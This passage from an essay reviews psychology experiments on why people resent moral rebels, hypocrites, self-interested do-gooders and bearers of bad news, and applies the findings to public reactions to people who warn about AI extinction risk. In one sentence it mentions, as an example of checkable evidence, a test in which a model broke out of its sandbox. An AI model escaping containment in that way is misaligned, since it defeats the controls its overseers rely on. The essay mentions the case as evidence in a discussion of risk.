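A second attempt to replicate the finding, a student project that Boyce and colleagues included in a 2023 collection, also failed. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists it under *The rejection of moral rebels* with a success rating of zero. The entry gives no effect size, so it is hard to say whether the students found no difference or, like Holubar, found one too small for their sample to confirm.

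Related research on affirmation is mixed. Affirmation had only weak effects when researchers used it to make eating animals seem more wrong. But *A Cleansing Fire* (Rothschild and Keefer, 2017) found that affirming people's moral identity weakened outrage that came from guilt. Participants in that research were angry about wrongdoing, however, not at someone who had behaved better than they had.

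### What is left of the 2008 result

The Replication Index blog gives another reason to doubt the original paper. When researchers run several small experiments and report them all, the results should vary a good deal by chance. In the first three experiments, the p-values are fairly close together, with three of the six at .02 or .03. The blog converts them to a scale on which chance alone would give a variance of 1. Their variance is 0.35, and the blog puts the probability of so little variation at about 5%. It concludes that such results are unlikely without questionable research practices.

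That conclusion is too strong. The standard calculation for six results with a variance of 0.35 gives a probability of about 11%, and adding the main comparison from the fourth experiment raises it to 20% or more. The suspicion may still be right, but these numbers are weak evidence for it.

The small samples are also a problem. With 12 or 15 people in a group, only a large difference can reach statistical significance, so the significant differences that small studies report tend to be overestimates. The men-only game and the Reproducibility Project's attempt had larger groups than the first two experiments, and their estimates for people who had complied are 0.61 and just under 0.5 standard deviations. A true effect of about half a standard deviation would fit both. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size requires about 64 people in each group, and none of these experiments had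 even half that many.

The Reproducibility Project also didn't compare participants with onlookers, which is the comparison that matters most here. It repeated the fourth experiment, which had no onlookers. It could show whether people who had gone along preferred an obedient peer to a rebel, but not whether bystanders felt differently. So its failure to replicate the result is very weak evidence for or against the role of self-involvement.

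A Dutch study, *Evaluating others if they stand up for their moral convictions* (2021), is harder to reconcile with the theory. Cramwinckel, Van den Bos and Dijk asked students, most of whom supported gay rights, to write an essay for or against them. Very few refused. The students then read a note from a supposed participant who had refused to write one of the two essays on moral grounds. The set-up resembles the 2008 speech experiment but is much larger, with 207 students and at least 50 in each group. Even students who had written against gay rights thought a person who refused to do so was more moral, more competent and more sociable than someone who refused to write in favour. Students who had written in favour thought the same.

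Much of that difference could have come from disapproval of a person who called homosexuality immoral. So in a second experiment the researchers replaced that person with a refuser who couldn't type because of an injury. Participants still thought well of the one who had refused on principle. They thought less of themselves instead, but only if they believed the experimenter would read their essay.

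These experiments show that a person can go along with something, watch someone else refuse, and admire the refuser. They don't flatly contradict the earlier experiments, since they included no obedient peer for the refuser to compete with and no pure onlookers. Cramwinckel, van den Bos and colleagues (2013) had already suggested that the reaction depends on shared values. In their account, people who hold the value a refuser appeals to will admire the refuser and think less of themselves.

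If that carries over to AI, an engineer who already thinks her company is moving too fast would admire a colleague who resigns over it and feel worse about her own decision to stay. The engineer imagined earlier, who agreed with every sentence of a resignation thread but still found its writer insufferable, would then be unusual, though Monin and colleagues' speech experiment suggests she would be typical. Nobody has run either experiment with AI engineers, and the two research groups have not explained why their participants reacted so differently. The reason may be that supporters of gay rights who have just written against them know at once what they have done, whereas the detective game's players learned only from the rebel that there was anything to object to.

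### Declining to sign

The clearest evidence for self-involvement comes from a study of grocery shopping, *When Do Morally Motivated Innovators Elicit Inspiration Instead of Irritation?* (Bolderdijk, Brouwer and Cornelissen, 2018). The researchers told participants about stores that sell food without packaging, so that customers bring their own containers. They then asked a randomly chosen half of the participants to support the opening of more such stores by following a link, entering personal details, signing a petition and sharing it on social media. They made the request tiresome on purpose, and 84% of those asked declined.

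Everyone then read a Facebook post by Tim, an invented fellow student who had signed and invited others to sign too. In one version he had signed to help the environment, and in the other because he was on a budget and wanted to buy only the quantities he needed. Participants rated him on a 7-point scale for qualities such as kindness, honesty and intelligence, and said whether they would like him as a friend or colleague.

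| Participants | Tim signed for the environment | Tim signed to save money |
|---|---|---|
| Had declined to sign | 4.41 | 5.08 |
| Were never asked | 5.65 | 4.98 |

People who had declined thought less of Tim when he acted for the environment than when he acted to save money (d = 0.59), while people who had never been in that position preferred the environmentalist (d = 0.76). Both groups rated the money-saving Tim about equally, although he too had done something the decliners wouldn't. So the decliners didn't seem to mind simply being outdone. Tim's moral reason lowered their rating of him by more than a point on the scale.

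Here too, the decliners were split in a way the average doesn't show. Their ratings of the environmentalist had a spread of 1.52 points, nearly three times the spread for the money-saver, so many of them must have liked him.

Decliners were also less satisfied with themselves after reading the environmentalist's post than after reading the money-saver's (4.92 against 5.55, d = 0.58). Tim's motive made no clear difference to how the other participants felt about themselves. Bolderdijk and colleagues conclude that he reminded decliners of their own shortcomings, and they doubt that anyone feared his disapproval, since he was only a name on a screen. But people can imagine being judged by strangers, as Minson and Monin's students did with vegetarians they hadn't met, and nobody asked the decliners what they thought Tim would think of them. The decliners also rated Tim before they rated themselves,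 so, as in the men-only detective game, it is unclear which reaction caused the other.

Claire Brouwer collected a convenience sample for her master's thesis by posting the survey on her Facebook page and letting it spread from there. More than half of the participants were in their twenties. Of the 284 people who started, the researchers excluded 22 who didn't finish, 29 who couldn't say correctly why Tim had signed, and 19 who had agreed to sign, which left 214.

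That last exclusion affects only one side of the experiment. The people who never received the request must have included some who would have said yes, and they stayed in. Perhaps they were the ones who admired the environmentalist, but they can't explain the whole reversal. If would-be signers made up 16% of that group and the rest felt as the decliners did, the would-be signers would have had to prefer the environmentalist by nearly 8 points, and the scale allows a difference of 6 at most.

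The researchers also made the comparison explicit by telling the decliners that Tim had received the same request and, "in contrast to you", had chosen to sign. Without that sentence, some decliners might not have thought about their own decision. Real advocates vary in how explicitly they make the comparison. Jacob Coxon made it when he asked his former colleagues about putting their heads down.

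The effect on the cause was much less clear than the effect on Tim. Decliners found the stores a little less appealing when the environmentalist recommended them (4.40 against 4.91), and the other participants found them a little more appealing (5.26 against 4.86). Neither difference was significant, although the two patterns differed from each other (p = .019). Irritation with the advocate may not have spread to what he recommended in this sample, but a larger one might show that it does.

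Most members of the public have never had to decide anything about how companies build AI, so they resemble the participants who never saw the request. Campaigners can change that by asking for something. If the result carries over, an organisation that asks strangers in the street to sign against superintelligence will gain some signatures, but more people will refuse, and those who refuse will have a new reason to find the next campaigner irritating.

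### Preferring not to know

People can also become involved by avoiding information. In earlier research on shopping, Julie Irwin found that people consider how a company made its goods if the information is on the label, but won't search a website or ask a salesperson for it. Ohio State News' *The ugly consumer* calls this being "willfully ignorant". Zane, Irwin and Walker Reczek (2016) asked what such shoppers think of people who do look for this information, in *Do less ethical consumers denigrate more ethical consumers?*

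Sustainable Brands' *Consumers Who Don't Seek Out Ethical Products Scoff at Those Who Do* describes the researchers' first study, in which 147 undergraduates expected to evaluate four brands of jeans that differed on only four attributes. Participants who chose not to learn about the working conditions behind the clothes tended to disparage shoppers who had looked, calling them boring and not sexy. Neither insult has much to do with ethics. "Preachy" describes how a vegetarian might treat a meat-eater, but it is hard to see how an interest in factory conditions makes anyone less sexy, so this looks more like an attempt to belittle those shoppers.

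According to Bolderdijk and colleagues, participants who had disparaged the ethical shoppers were also less angry at unethical companies afterwards and less inclined to support ethical products. Zane and colleagues' explanation is that people partly work out their own attitudes by observing what they do. Someone who has just mocked a conscientious shopper may conclude that he doesn't care much about such things.

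This is the reverse of Minson and Monin's tentative, hopeful suggestion that people who have put the messenger down have less need to resist the message, and it makes their suggestion harder to accept. If mockery works the same way with AI, an engineer who jokes about a "doomer" at lunch may care a little less about safety afterward, even if they only meant to relieve some discomfort.

In another study by Zane and colleagues, participants judged the ethical shoppers less harshly when they first got a chance to donate to charity, according to the Real Good Center at the University of Florida. The researchers took this as a sign that people want to behave ethically and feel bad when someone else's conduct highlights that they haven't. Like self-affirmation, a donation restores a person's good opinion of himself, but it does so through something good he does now instead of something good he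 remembers doing.

An engineer who reads a resignation thread could get a similar second chance if the person resigning asked readers for a smaller sacrifice than resigning, as Coxon did in his last post. A researcher could test fairly cheaply whether engineers who take up such an offer then think better of the person who made it. The researcher would give half the readers the chance to sign an open letter, then ask all of them what they think of him.

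## Suspicion of the motives of those who warn

A listener who has never worked on AI has made no decision that Jacob Coxon's resignation could make look wrong, but she may still wonder what he gets out of it. People tend to take a moral warning as evidence that the speaker is a good person. If they come to think the speaker has claimed that credit without earning it, they can turn against him even if they don't feel accused.

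### What condemning others implies about the speaker

Jordan, Sommers, Bloom and Rand (2017) argue in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* that people judge hypocrites harshly for false signalling. Someone who condemns a bad act implies that he doesn't do it, so a hypocrite gets a good reputation by deception.

*We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes five online studies. In the first, 619 people read stories about possible wrongdoing, such as a student cheating on a take-home exam. They thought better of a character who condemned the behaviour, but only if they didn't know how the character behaved. Condemning the behaviour even improved a character's reputation more than saying outright that she didn't do it.

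Jordan and colleagues then compared characters who privately did what they had condemned with others who had falsely denied doing it. The hypocrites averaged 32 points on a sliding scale, the liars 36, and people who did the same things but had said nothing 45. The gap between hypocrites and liars is small (d = 0.26), and in a repeat with 338 people it shrank to 1.5 points, which could easily be due to chance. The evidence that people think less of those who give a false impression of virtue is much stronger than the evidence that they judge hypocrisy more harshly than lying.

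Another of the studies introduced "honest hypocrites", who condemn something but admit that they sometimes do it. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did it and said nothing about it. Admitting to an unrelated wrong of similar seriousness didn't help, which suggests that the confession works by correcting the false impression the condemnation gives.

An executive who says AI could kill everyone while his company builds it looks like a hypocrite, but he is open about what his company does. If these results carry over, people should treat him like the honest hypocrites, but they may not. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty*, which reports six studies with 3,545 participants, suggests that people can be judged more harshly for an openly flexible stance, such as "It is sometimes okay to lie", than for hypocrisy. "This technology is dangerous and we have to build it" is also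 a flexible stance. The honest hypocrites had also confessed to fairly ordinary failings, and confessing to gambling with people's lives may not be as disarming. In a later review, *When does moral engagement risk triggering a hypocrite penalty?*, Jordan and Sommers (2022) conclude that hypocrites sometimes, but not always, incur an extra penalty.

### Why doing some good can look worse than doing none

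In 2014 Newman and Cain reported that people can think less of someone who does good for selfish reasons than of someone who is merely selfish, an effect they called tainted altruism. Alcala, Johnson and colleagues repeated two of their experiments in a preregistered study, *The tainted altruism effect* (2022), with a sample of 501 American adults that matched the country's population by age, sex and ethnicity.

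Participants read about Frank Mulberry, a fictional department store owner who spent several million dollars to improve his company's reputation and attract customers. In one version he gave the money to a children's hospital, and in the other he bought advertising. Some participants also read a reminder that he could have chosen the other option. Everyone rated how ethical he was, how much they approved of his actions and how much they liked him, on scales from 1 to 9.

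| What Mulberry did | Average rating, no reminder | Average rating, with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Gave to the hospital | 5.28 | 6.56 |
| Bought advertising | 6.76 | 5.58 |

Without the reminder, Mulberry's rating was about a point and a half lower when he gave millions to sick children (d = 0.84). The reminder reversed the result. Newman and Cain argue that people compare a self-interested donor with a purely generous one and judge him less favorably. People don't spontaneously ask whether someone who buys advertising could have been more generous.

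Alcala and colleagues also asked participants how deceptive Mulberry was. They rated him 5.06 when he gave to the hospital and 3.36 when he bought advertising, although neither version mentioned him lying to anyone. Participants may have assumed he wanted people to think he was kind.

In *Social Rewards Protection Theory*, Hafenbrädl (2026) argues that people reserve praise, trust and status for good deeds that require sacrifice, and that they treat anyone who seems to claim these rewards without making a sacrifice as a cheat. He tested this in six experiments with 4,732 people in total. In the experiment closest to an AI company's position, Alex, who owns a small drug company, asks rich investors for loans. She expects a $7 million profit and plans to give the drug free to poor people in developing countries, which would save thousands of lives a year. The loans carry no risk and a fixed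 interest rate, so her profit makes no difference to the lenders.

When Alex told investors about the free drugs but not the profit, participants rated her morality at 6.32 out of 9. They rated a version of Alex who had no plan to help the poor higher, at 7.45 (d = 0.61). She scored highest, at 7.99, when she told investors about both the free drugs and the profit, which suggests that her rating in the first case was low because she left out what she stood to gain.

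One of Hafenbrädl's own experiments suggests that he goes too far in concluding that doing good carries no risk of this kind as long as the motive is transparent. Participants played a game in which they could send a partner up to 30 cents in the hope of getting some back. Some partners had refused to give to charity until they were offered a bonus for doing so. Participants who knew only that such a partner had donated and had been paid for it sent 5.6 cents less than they had planned to if the partner boasted of the donation, and 2.6 cents less if the partner admitted to the bonus. Admitting to the bonus roughly halved the loss, but participants still trusted these partners less than partners they knew nothing about.

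If this psychology applies to AI, people might dislike a company that sells its models and warns of extinction more than one that sells them and never mentions it, because the warning leads people to compare the company with someone who cares only about safety. A company could reduce the suspicion by saying plainly how the policy it wants would affect its profits, though nobody has tested that with an AI company.

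Giving up money may not be enough to clear an individual advocate of suspicion either. In another of Hafenbrädl's experiments, 401 people at a European business school read about good deeds, such as giving blood, with randomly assigned motives. They rated people who acted to win praise, liking, trust or status about 1.4 points worse on the 9-point scale than people who had done nothing generous and had just bought novels or gone on a hike. A researcher who resigns can prove that he gave up shares much more easily than he can prove that he doesn't enjoy the attention.

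### Good deeds with an audience

Publicity causes suspicion even when no money is involved. *Virtue Discounting* (Kraft-Todd, Kleiman-Weiner and Young, 2023) reports 14 studies in which 9,360 online participants rated people as less virtuous when they did good in public than in private. Observers mostly seemed to infer that the public actors cared less about principle. The wording of the early experiments nearly stated this, since it described a woman who was especially generous when watched because it would help her reputation. Later versions dropped that explanation and described only what she did in private or in public.

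The discount was larger for generosity than for fairness. One reason may be that people expect everyone to be fair, so a fair person doesn't seem to be asking for special credit.

*Charity or Solidarity?* (Trenfield, Szanton and colleagues, 2026) reports seven studies, with 1,690 participants, about people who explain their own good deeds. In the first, 100 participants read that two men had each given $100 to a local organisation, one out of generosity and the other out of a sense of justice. The experimenters supplied these motives, so participants had little reason to doubt them. Sixty-four thought the generous man was more genuine, and 36 chose the other.

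That preference reversed when donors described their own motives. Participants saw donors who cited generosity as less moral, less warm and less competent than those who cited justice, and as more eager to improve their reputations. Talking about their giving made all donors look worse, but the effect was larger for those who called it generosity.

AI risk advocates can't avoid this suspicion by keeping quiet, because a private warning reaches nobody. But they can choose how to explain their motives, or let others explain them. "I want to save humanity" sounds like generosity, while "these companies have no right to decide this for everyone" sounds more like justice. Coxon's complaint that private companies shouldn't make the decision alone is closer to an appeal to justice, so it may have drawn less suspicion than talk of a mission would have. Even if people think less of his character,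 he may still have as much influence. Kraft-Todd and colleagues point out that a friend who gives publicly is likely to inspire more giving than an anonymous donor, even if people think the anonymous donor is more virtuous.

### Calculating how to do the most good

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many people came to worry about AI through it, and critics often cite this connection as a reason to distrust them. The movement's habit of calculating how to do good may also be unpopular in itself.

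*Does maximizing good make people look bad?* (Montealegre, Bush and colleagues, 2025) compared people who choose a charity by weighing its cost-effectiveness with people who choose by empathising with those it helps. Across seven studies, participants saw the donors who weighed cost-effectiveness as less moral and less desirable as friends or partners. People also expected this reaction, and when the researchers drew attention to reputation, participants became more likely to support causes that evoked more empathy but did less good for the money.

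*Moral signaling through donations of money and time* similarly reports that people find giving time more praiseworthy than giving money, though they believe, correctly, that time usually does less good. They see giving time as a sign of greater emotional investment.

Preferring people who help out of sympathy makes some sense when you are choosing a friend. Someone who is moved by your distress will probably help you next time, whereas someone who calculates may decide that a stranger needs the help more. But a forecaster's warmth is weak evidence about whether the forecast is right.

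People who warn about AI risk often sound cold and numerical. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10%. On the BBC's Newsnight in September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton called that estimate "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." A viewer might reasonably wonder how anyone can discuss the death of everyone so calmly.

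Montealegre and colleagues didn't study forecasts, however, and estimating a probability is different from deciding whom to help. Their result applies more directly to advocates who argue that a dollar spent on preventing extinction does more good than a dollar spent on malaria nets. If advocates show strong feeling, critics may call them hysterical instead of cold.

### Are the warnings a corporate plot?

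AI companies warn that their products could be catastrophically dangerous but keep building them. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes three of cynics' explanations. One is that the warnings are hype, since a system capable of killing everyone must also be capable of running an office. Another is that they are a distraction, since newspaper space devoted to extinction can't go to plagiarism or water use. The most popular is regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. If AI is that dangerous, governments might trust it only to a few large, well-connected companies and ban everyone else.

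In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) complains that journalists covering Coxon and Hubinger hardly asked where their claims came from, and assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. In his view, the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, and the extinction story flatters them by implying that only a genius could build something so dangerous. He thinks they have told the story so successfully that they "now seem to believe this myth themselves."

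That last remark separates Ball from people who think the warnings are a lie, since someone can sincerely hold a belief because it flatters him. But Ball also says the industry imposed the story, which is hard to accept given his own essay. He traces the warnings to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and to Stephen Hawking. Neither man was selling AI, so the industry may have amplified the idea but didn't invent it.

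Alexander replies that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a survey of AI researchers, mostly academics, and the cases of Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Bengio is the better example, because Hinton worked at Google until he resigned to speak out. Alexander also points to people who risked losing money so that they could warn. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. If warnings were good advertising, LeCun would have a reason to issue them, because he runs an AI company worth $3 billion, but he says he isn't worried.

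Alexander's other main argument is that the warnings came before the business interests they are said to serve. Dario Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in October 2013, in a 62-page debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei didn't work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told a podcast that he hoped AI developers could be made to cooperate on safety. He also hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who suggested to executives that the labs form a coalition to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how they could raise more money instead, which suggests that Brockman didn't see talk of catastrophe as a way to raise it.

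This is strong evidence that Amodei didn't make up his fears to sell Claude. Coxon, who accuses the companies of recklessness, also supports it. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone, and an accuser has little reason to vouch for their sincerity unless he thinks it is real.

Alexander goes too far when he calls all the stories "clearly false", because each can be partly true without anyone plotting. An executive may sincerely fear extinction and also notice that saying so impresses customers. Coverage of extinction may crowd out coverage of plagiarism even if nobody planned it. Someone who honestly wants strict safety rules may prefer the kind his own company can afford. A belief from 2013 can't settle any of this, since Amodei had no company to favour then.

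Pointing to independent experts doesn't fully answer Ball either. Hinton and Bengio helped invent the technology, so the idea that it is powerful enough to end the world flatters them too, whoever pays them. Answering that objection would require examining their reasons for worrying.

Capture is the easiest of the charges to check, because a proposal's effects don't depend on its supporters' motives. A licence that only the largest companies could afford would protect them from competitors. A ban on superintelligence, like the one Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar planned, would restrict most the companies closest to building it. Someone who suspects capture can therefore oppose the licence and support the ban without deciding whether Amodei is sincere.

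### A fair discount for self-interest

It is reasonable to give less weight to a warning from someone who profits by it. How much less depends on how likely the speaker would be to give the warning if it were false:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance he warns if the danger is real ÷ chance he warns if it isn't)

Suppose a listener puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. She thinks an independent scientist would warn 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. His warning multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 19, and raises her estimate to about 17%. She thinks an executive who gains from warnings would give one 80% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it weren't. His warning raises her estimate only to about 7%. If he would say the same thing whatever the facts, she should stay at 5%. (All these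 numbers are invented.)

A conflict of interest can make a warning worthless as evidence, but it doesn't normally make the danger less likely. A listener who lowers their estimate of the danger from 5% to 1% because an AI company issued the warning needs a further reason, such as a belief that companies warn more when there is nothing to fear. The conflict is also a reason to discount only the claims that people must take on trust. If the company publishes a test in which a model broke out of its sandbox, other people can examine the test.

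The same rule applies to people who offer reassurance. LeCun also has a company whose success may depend on what people believe about AI. Someone who dismisses Amodei's warnings because he runs an AI company, but accepts LeCun's word that there is nothing to worry about, is applying the rule to only one side.

People seem to apply such standards unevenly. *Climate hypocrisy attacks are bipartisan, but their psychological impact is unequal* reports two preregistered studies with 962 participants, who blamed a person more for the same environmental damage if that person had spoken up for climate protection. The extra blame was smaller among strong supporters of climate policy, and when the hypocrite was on the participant's own political side. *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* proposes that people often call someone a hypocrite because his message threatens them and the charge helps them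 reject it. A charge made for that reason can still be accurate.

Resentment is easier to suspect when a critic keeps changing the accusation. If a critic calls Coxon greedy, then learns that he left before his Anthropic shares vested and calls him an attention-seeker instead, the critic probably never cared much about the shares.

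## Dislike of people who bring bad news or criticise from outside

Someone who warns about AI can lose goodwill even without claiming moral credit or making anyone feel accused. People tend to dislike whoever gives them bad news. They also take criticism of their group worse from an outsider than from a fellow member. Neither reaction requires listeners to compare their own conduct with the speaker's. Psychologists have studied both reactions using lotteries, flight delays and insults to nations.

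### The person who reads out the number

*Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments on people who deliver bad news they did nothing to cause. In the first, a preregistered laboratory experiment, participants could win $2 depending on whether a research assistant drew an odd or an even number from a hat. The assistant handed the number to a colleague, who read it out. Participants who lost liked the colleague less than those who won did, even though the colleague plainly had no influence over the draw.

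That comparison alone can't show whether losing made people colder or winning made them warmer. The losers may also have been in a bad mood and thought less of everyone in the room. *"Shooting the messenger" is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019) describes a later experiment that counts against the mood explanation. Participants imagined one nurse telling them whether a skin biopsy had found cancer, while another was there to schedule a follow-up appointment. Bad news made them like the first nurse less, but it didn't change how much they liked the second. John and colleagues also found that the effect differs from people's reaction to information they merely disagree with.

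The researchers think people dislike the messenger because they want bad luck to make sense. An unlucky number drawn from a hat has no reason behind it, but someone's ill will would be a reason, and the person delivering the news is the nearest candidate. Participants who received bad news felt a stronger desire to make sense of things, and when the researchers stimulated that desire, participants disliked the messenger more. They also disliked the messenger more when the bad news was surprising. In one scenario, an airport employee announced a three-hour delay. Some participants read that flights would still leave in the scheduled order, and others read that another plane now had their departure slot. The second group liked the employee less, although the delay was the same.

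The airport result has a simpler explanation, however. A passenger who loses her slot to another plane has a grievance, probably against the airline, and the employee is the only part of the airline she can see. Her dislike of the employee need not come from a search for meaning in bad luck. The $2 draw avoids this problem because nobody had treated the losers unfairly.

In another experiment, participants could win 50 cents by guessing whether the main headline in the next day's Wall Street Journal would have an odd or even number of words. The next day a research assistant told them the result. Those who had guessed wrong liked her less and thought she had hoped they would guess wrong. John and colleagues generally found that people who disliked a messenger more also suspected worse motives. Either the dislike or the suspicion could have caused the other, so in their last two experiments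 they varied the messenger's motives directly. Participants who knew that the messenger meant well disliked her less for bringing bad news.

People apparently dislike the bearer of bad news less when the messenger shares their interests. Everyday Psych's *The Bearer of Bad News* reports that people were less negative about a research assistant who would have won money if they had won. Apologies and expressions of sympathy did not have this effect. That makes sense if people suspect the messenger of malice, because anyone can apologise, but a messenger who would have gained from their win is very unlikely to have wanted them to lose.

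### Criticism from outside the group

In 2002 Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson tested how people respond to praise and criticism of their own group, attributing the same remarks to either a group member or an outsider. *Rules of engagement* (Adelman and Verkuyten, 2019) reports that people were equally open to praise from both, but more defensive when the criticism came from an outsider. Psychologists call this the intergroup sensitivity effect. Better arguments don't seem to make people less defensive towards outsiders, as Esposo and colleagues (2013) found in a different paper called *Shooting the messenger*.

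The main explanation is again the intent people infer. They suppose that a member who criticises the group wants to improve it, while an outsider may want to hurt it. Members lose this advantage if researchers describe them as having only weak ties to the group. Ian Bremmer's jibe about Jacob Coxon's short time at Anthropic could have the same effect, whether or not Bremmer intended it.

Thürmer and McCrea (2021) write in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect* that many of the early studies were too small and measured only opinions. Their own experiment was preregistered and large enough to detect the effect, and they found it in both ratings and behaviour. It counts as a successful replication of their earlier paper, *Beyond motivated reasoning* (2018), though not an independent one.

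*Message source effects on rejection and costly punishment of criticism across cultures* (Thürmer, McCrea and Beck, 2025) then extended the experiment to Canada, China and Japan, again with preregistration. Each of the 2,207 participants read four comments of just over 60 words that described a country's people as difficult to work with. Two comments were about the participant's own country and two were about another country. In each pair, one comment was attributed to a citizen of the country it criticised and the other to a foreigner. A computer randomly matched the texts with these authors, so differences in wording can't explain the results.

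Participants rated each comment and the commenter, then decided how many tickets, from 0 to 12, the commenter deserved in a lottery for about US$50. Participants themselves received 5 tickets plus half the number they awarded, so someone who gave a commenter nothing got 5 tickets from that round instead of a possible 11.

In all three countries, people rejected a foreigner's criticism of their nation more than the same criticism from a compatriot, and Thürmer and colleagues report that they also paid to punish the critic. The effect was largest in China. With so many participants, even small differences reach statistical significance, so this is better evidence that the effect exists than that it is large. Participants also gave up only a few chances at $50 to express their annoyance.

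Canadian and Japanese participants, but not Chinese participants, also objected more to an outsider's criticism than to an insider's when the target was a country other than their own. They may be following a general rule that people should criticise only their own side, since loyalty to their own country can't explain this.

Adelman and Verkuyten tested that rule on a political subject. They told 808 ethnic Dutch adults about a man in Gouda who had put up a poster about problems with the reception of refugees. The poster blamed either the Dutch or refugees, and the man was named either Johan Kok or Yusuf Hamdi. In every version, he had grown up and worked in the Netherlands. Participants rated how much they agreed with him from 1 to 7.

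| Who put up the poster | "The Dutch are the problem" | "Refugees are the problem" |
|---|---|---|
| Johan Kok | 3.75 | 2.96 |
| Yusuf Hamdi | 2.92 | 3.21 |

Participants agreed more with men who blamed their own group (d = 0.36), were more willing to let them express their opinion (d = 0.37) and were less keen to have their posters removed (d = 0.26). When each man blamed the other group, participants agreed with Kok about as little as with Hamdi, so they were not simply siding with the Dutchman. However, most of the pattern comes from Kok blaming the Dutch. The difference between Hamdi's two posters was not quite statistically significant.

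Two further studies by Adelman and Verkuyten again found that people preferred internal critics and thought them more constructive and better informed. That preference is partly sensible, since a Dutch person has little to gain by criticising the Dutch. Experiments that keep the wording of a criticism identical show that people respond to its source, but not that they are wrong to do so.

### Saying that you mean to help

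If people reject critics because they suspect hostile motives, critics might do better by stating their motives. *Beneficial effects of communicating intentions when delivering moral criticism* (Rösler, van Nunspeet and Ellemers, 2024) tested this in two preregistered studies. In the first, 44 Dutch participants made 80 choices online about how to split an imaginary €20 between themselves and a charity. All had said beforehand that giving money to people in need was important to them. To make sure some choices were selfish, the researchers promised a small bonus to the ten people who gave least.

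After each choice, participants saw a face and then a word describing the participant's character, such as "uncooperative" after a selfish choice. The words supposedly came from people in an earlier experiment who had judged similar choices. Some of these people were insiders, whose attitude to sharing money was similar to the participant's, and others were outsiders, whose attitude was different.

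Some participants also saw a reason for each verdict. Helpful critics wanted to remind the participant that he or she had called donating important. Other critics wrote lines such as "I seem to be a better person than you are."

When critics gave no reason, participants rated outsiders' intentions 0.74 points worse than insiders' on a 7-point scale, and outsiders' criticism 0.16 points less fair. Neither gap was significant when critics gave reasons. The gap in assumed intentions clearly shrank, but the change in the fairness gap could easily have been chance (p = .166).

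Participants rated the intentions of helpful critics 1.87 points higher than those of critics who claimed to be better people, which mostly shows that participants believed what the critics said. They also rated the helpful critics' verdicts 0.25 points fairer, but this comparison doesn't show whether offering help raised the fairness ratings or boasting lowered them.

The second study settled that by showing each of 34 participants all three kinds of critic. Participants rated verdicts from critics who offered help 0.09 of a point fairer than verdicts from critics who gave no reason. The difference was significant (p = .019) but less than a tenth of the spread in the ratings, and it was about the same for insiders and outsiders. Participants still thought the criticism very unfair, with average ratings below 2 out of 7. They had some reason to, because a person could give the charity €12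 of the €20 and still count as selfish under the researchers' rule.

The helpful sentence expressed goodwill, but it also reminded participants of a value they had professed. They may have found the verdict slightly fairer because it held them to their own standard, regardless of how kind they thought the critic was. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Simple Way to Make Giving Feedback Easier* advises managers to state their good intentions before criticising someone. This is easy to do, but Rösler and colleagues' second study gives little reason to expect much from it.

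Surprisingly, boasting was no worse than silence. Participants may have already assumed that silent critics felt superior, as the meat-eaters in Minson and Monin's study assumed of vegetarians. Or they may have stopped reading these sentences after seeing dozens of them.

Brain recordings from the second study make it less likely that boasting left fairness ratings unchanged because participants weren't paying attention. Rösler and colleagues had enough usable data from 21 participants. They expected an offer of help to increase the P300, a brain response that occurs about a third of a second after the verdict and that researchers associate with attention. Boasting increased it instead, so participants seem to have noticed the boasts.

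An earlier response, the P200, was smaller when the critic had offered help. The researchers hadn't predicted this difference and noticed it only when they inspected the data, but they suggest that participants were less on guard. Neither recording measures dislike, and neither study asked participants how much they liked the critics. The results concern whether criticism seems fair and well meant, which is closer to distrust than to resentment.

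### Carrying the results over to AI

None of these experiments involved a warning about AI, so applying them to one is inference. The bad-news effect occurs only if the listener takes the news as bad, so it can't explain the scorn of someone who thinks talk of extinction is absurd. It should be strongest in people who find the warning plausible and hadn't expected it. A retired teacher who hears Geoffrey Hinton for the first time should therefore dislike the messenger more than an engineer at an AI company would, because the engineer has probably heard such warnings for years. If self-involvement caused the dislike, we would expect the engineer to dislike the messenger more.

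In the laboratory, the bad news was also final, because someone had already drawn the number. A warning about AI is a forecast of something people can still change. That could help the speaker, who can offer listeners something to do, or hurt him, because listeners can dismiss the forecast by deciding he is a crank. Participants in the laboratory could not have won the $2 by dismissing the speaker. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger. They also don't establish that dislike grows with the stakes, although the stakes ranged from 50 cents to an imagined cancer.

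People who lose a lottery have nobody to blame except whoever is present. Someone who hears that companies are risking her life can blame the companies, and may direct her anger at them rather than at the speaker. This could help a campaigner from outside the industry, but not an AI executive who gives the same warning, since he is one of the people responsible.

Few listeners could seriously think that Coxon wants everyone to die, since he would die too. He shares their stake in the outcome, like the research assistant who won only if the participant won. But anyone who has risked his reputation on a forecast has some interest in being right, at least about disasters that people would survive. A listener who senses this may suspect him of looking forward to such disasters.

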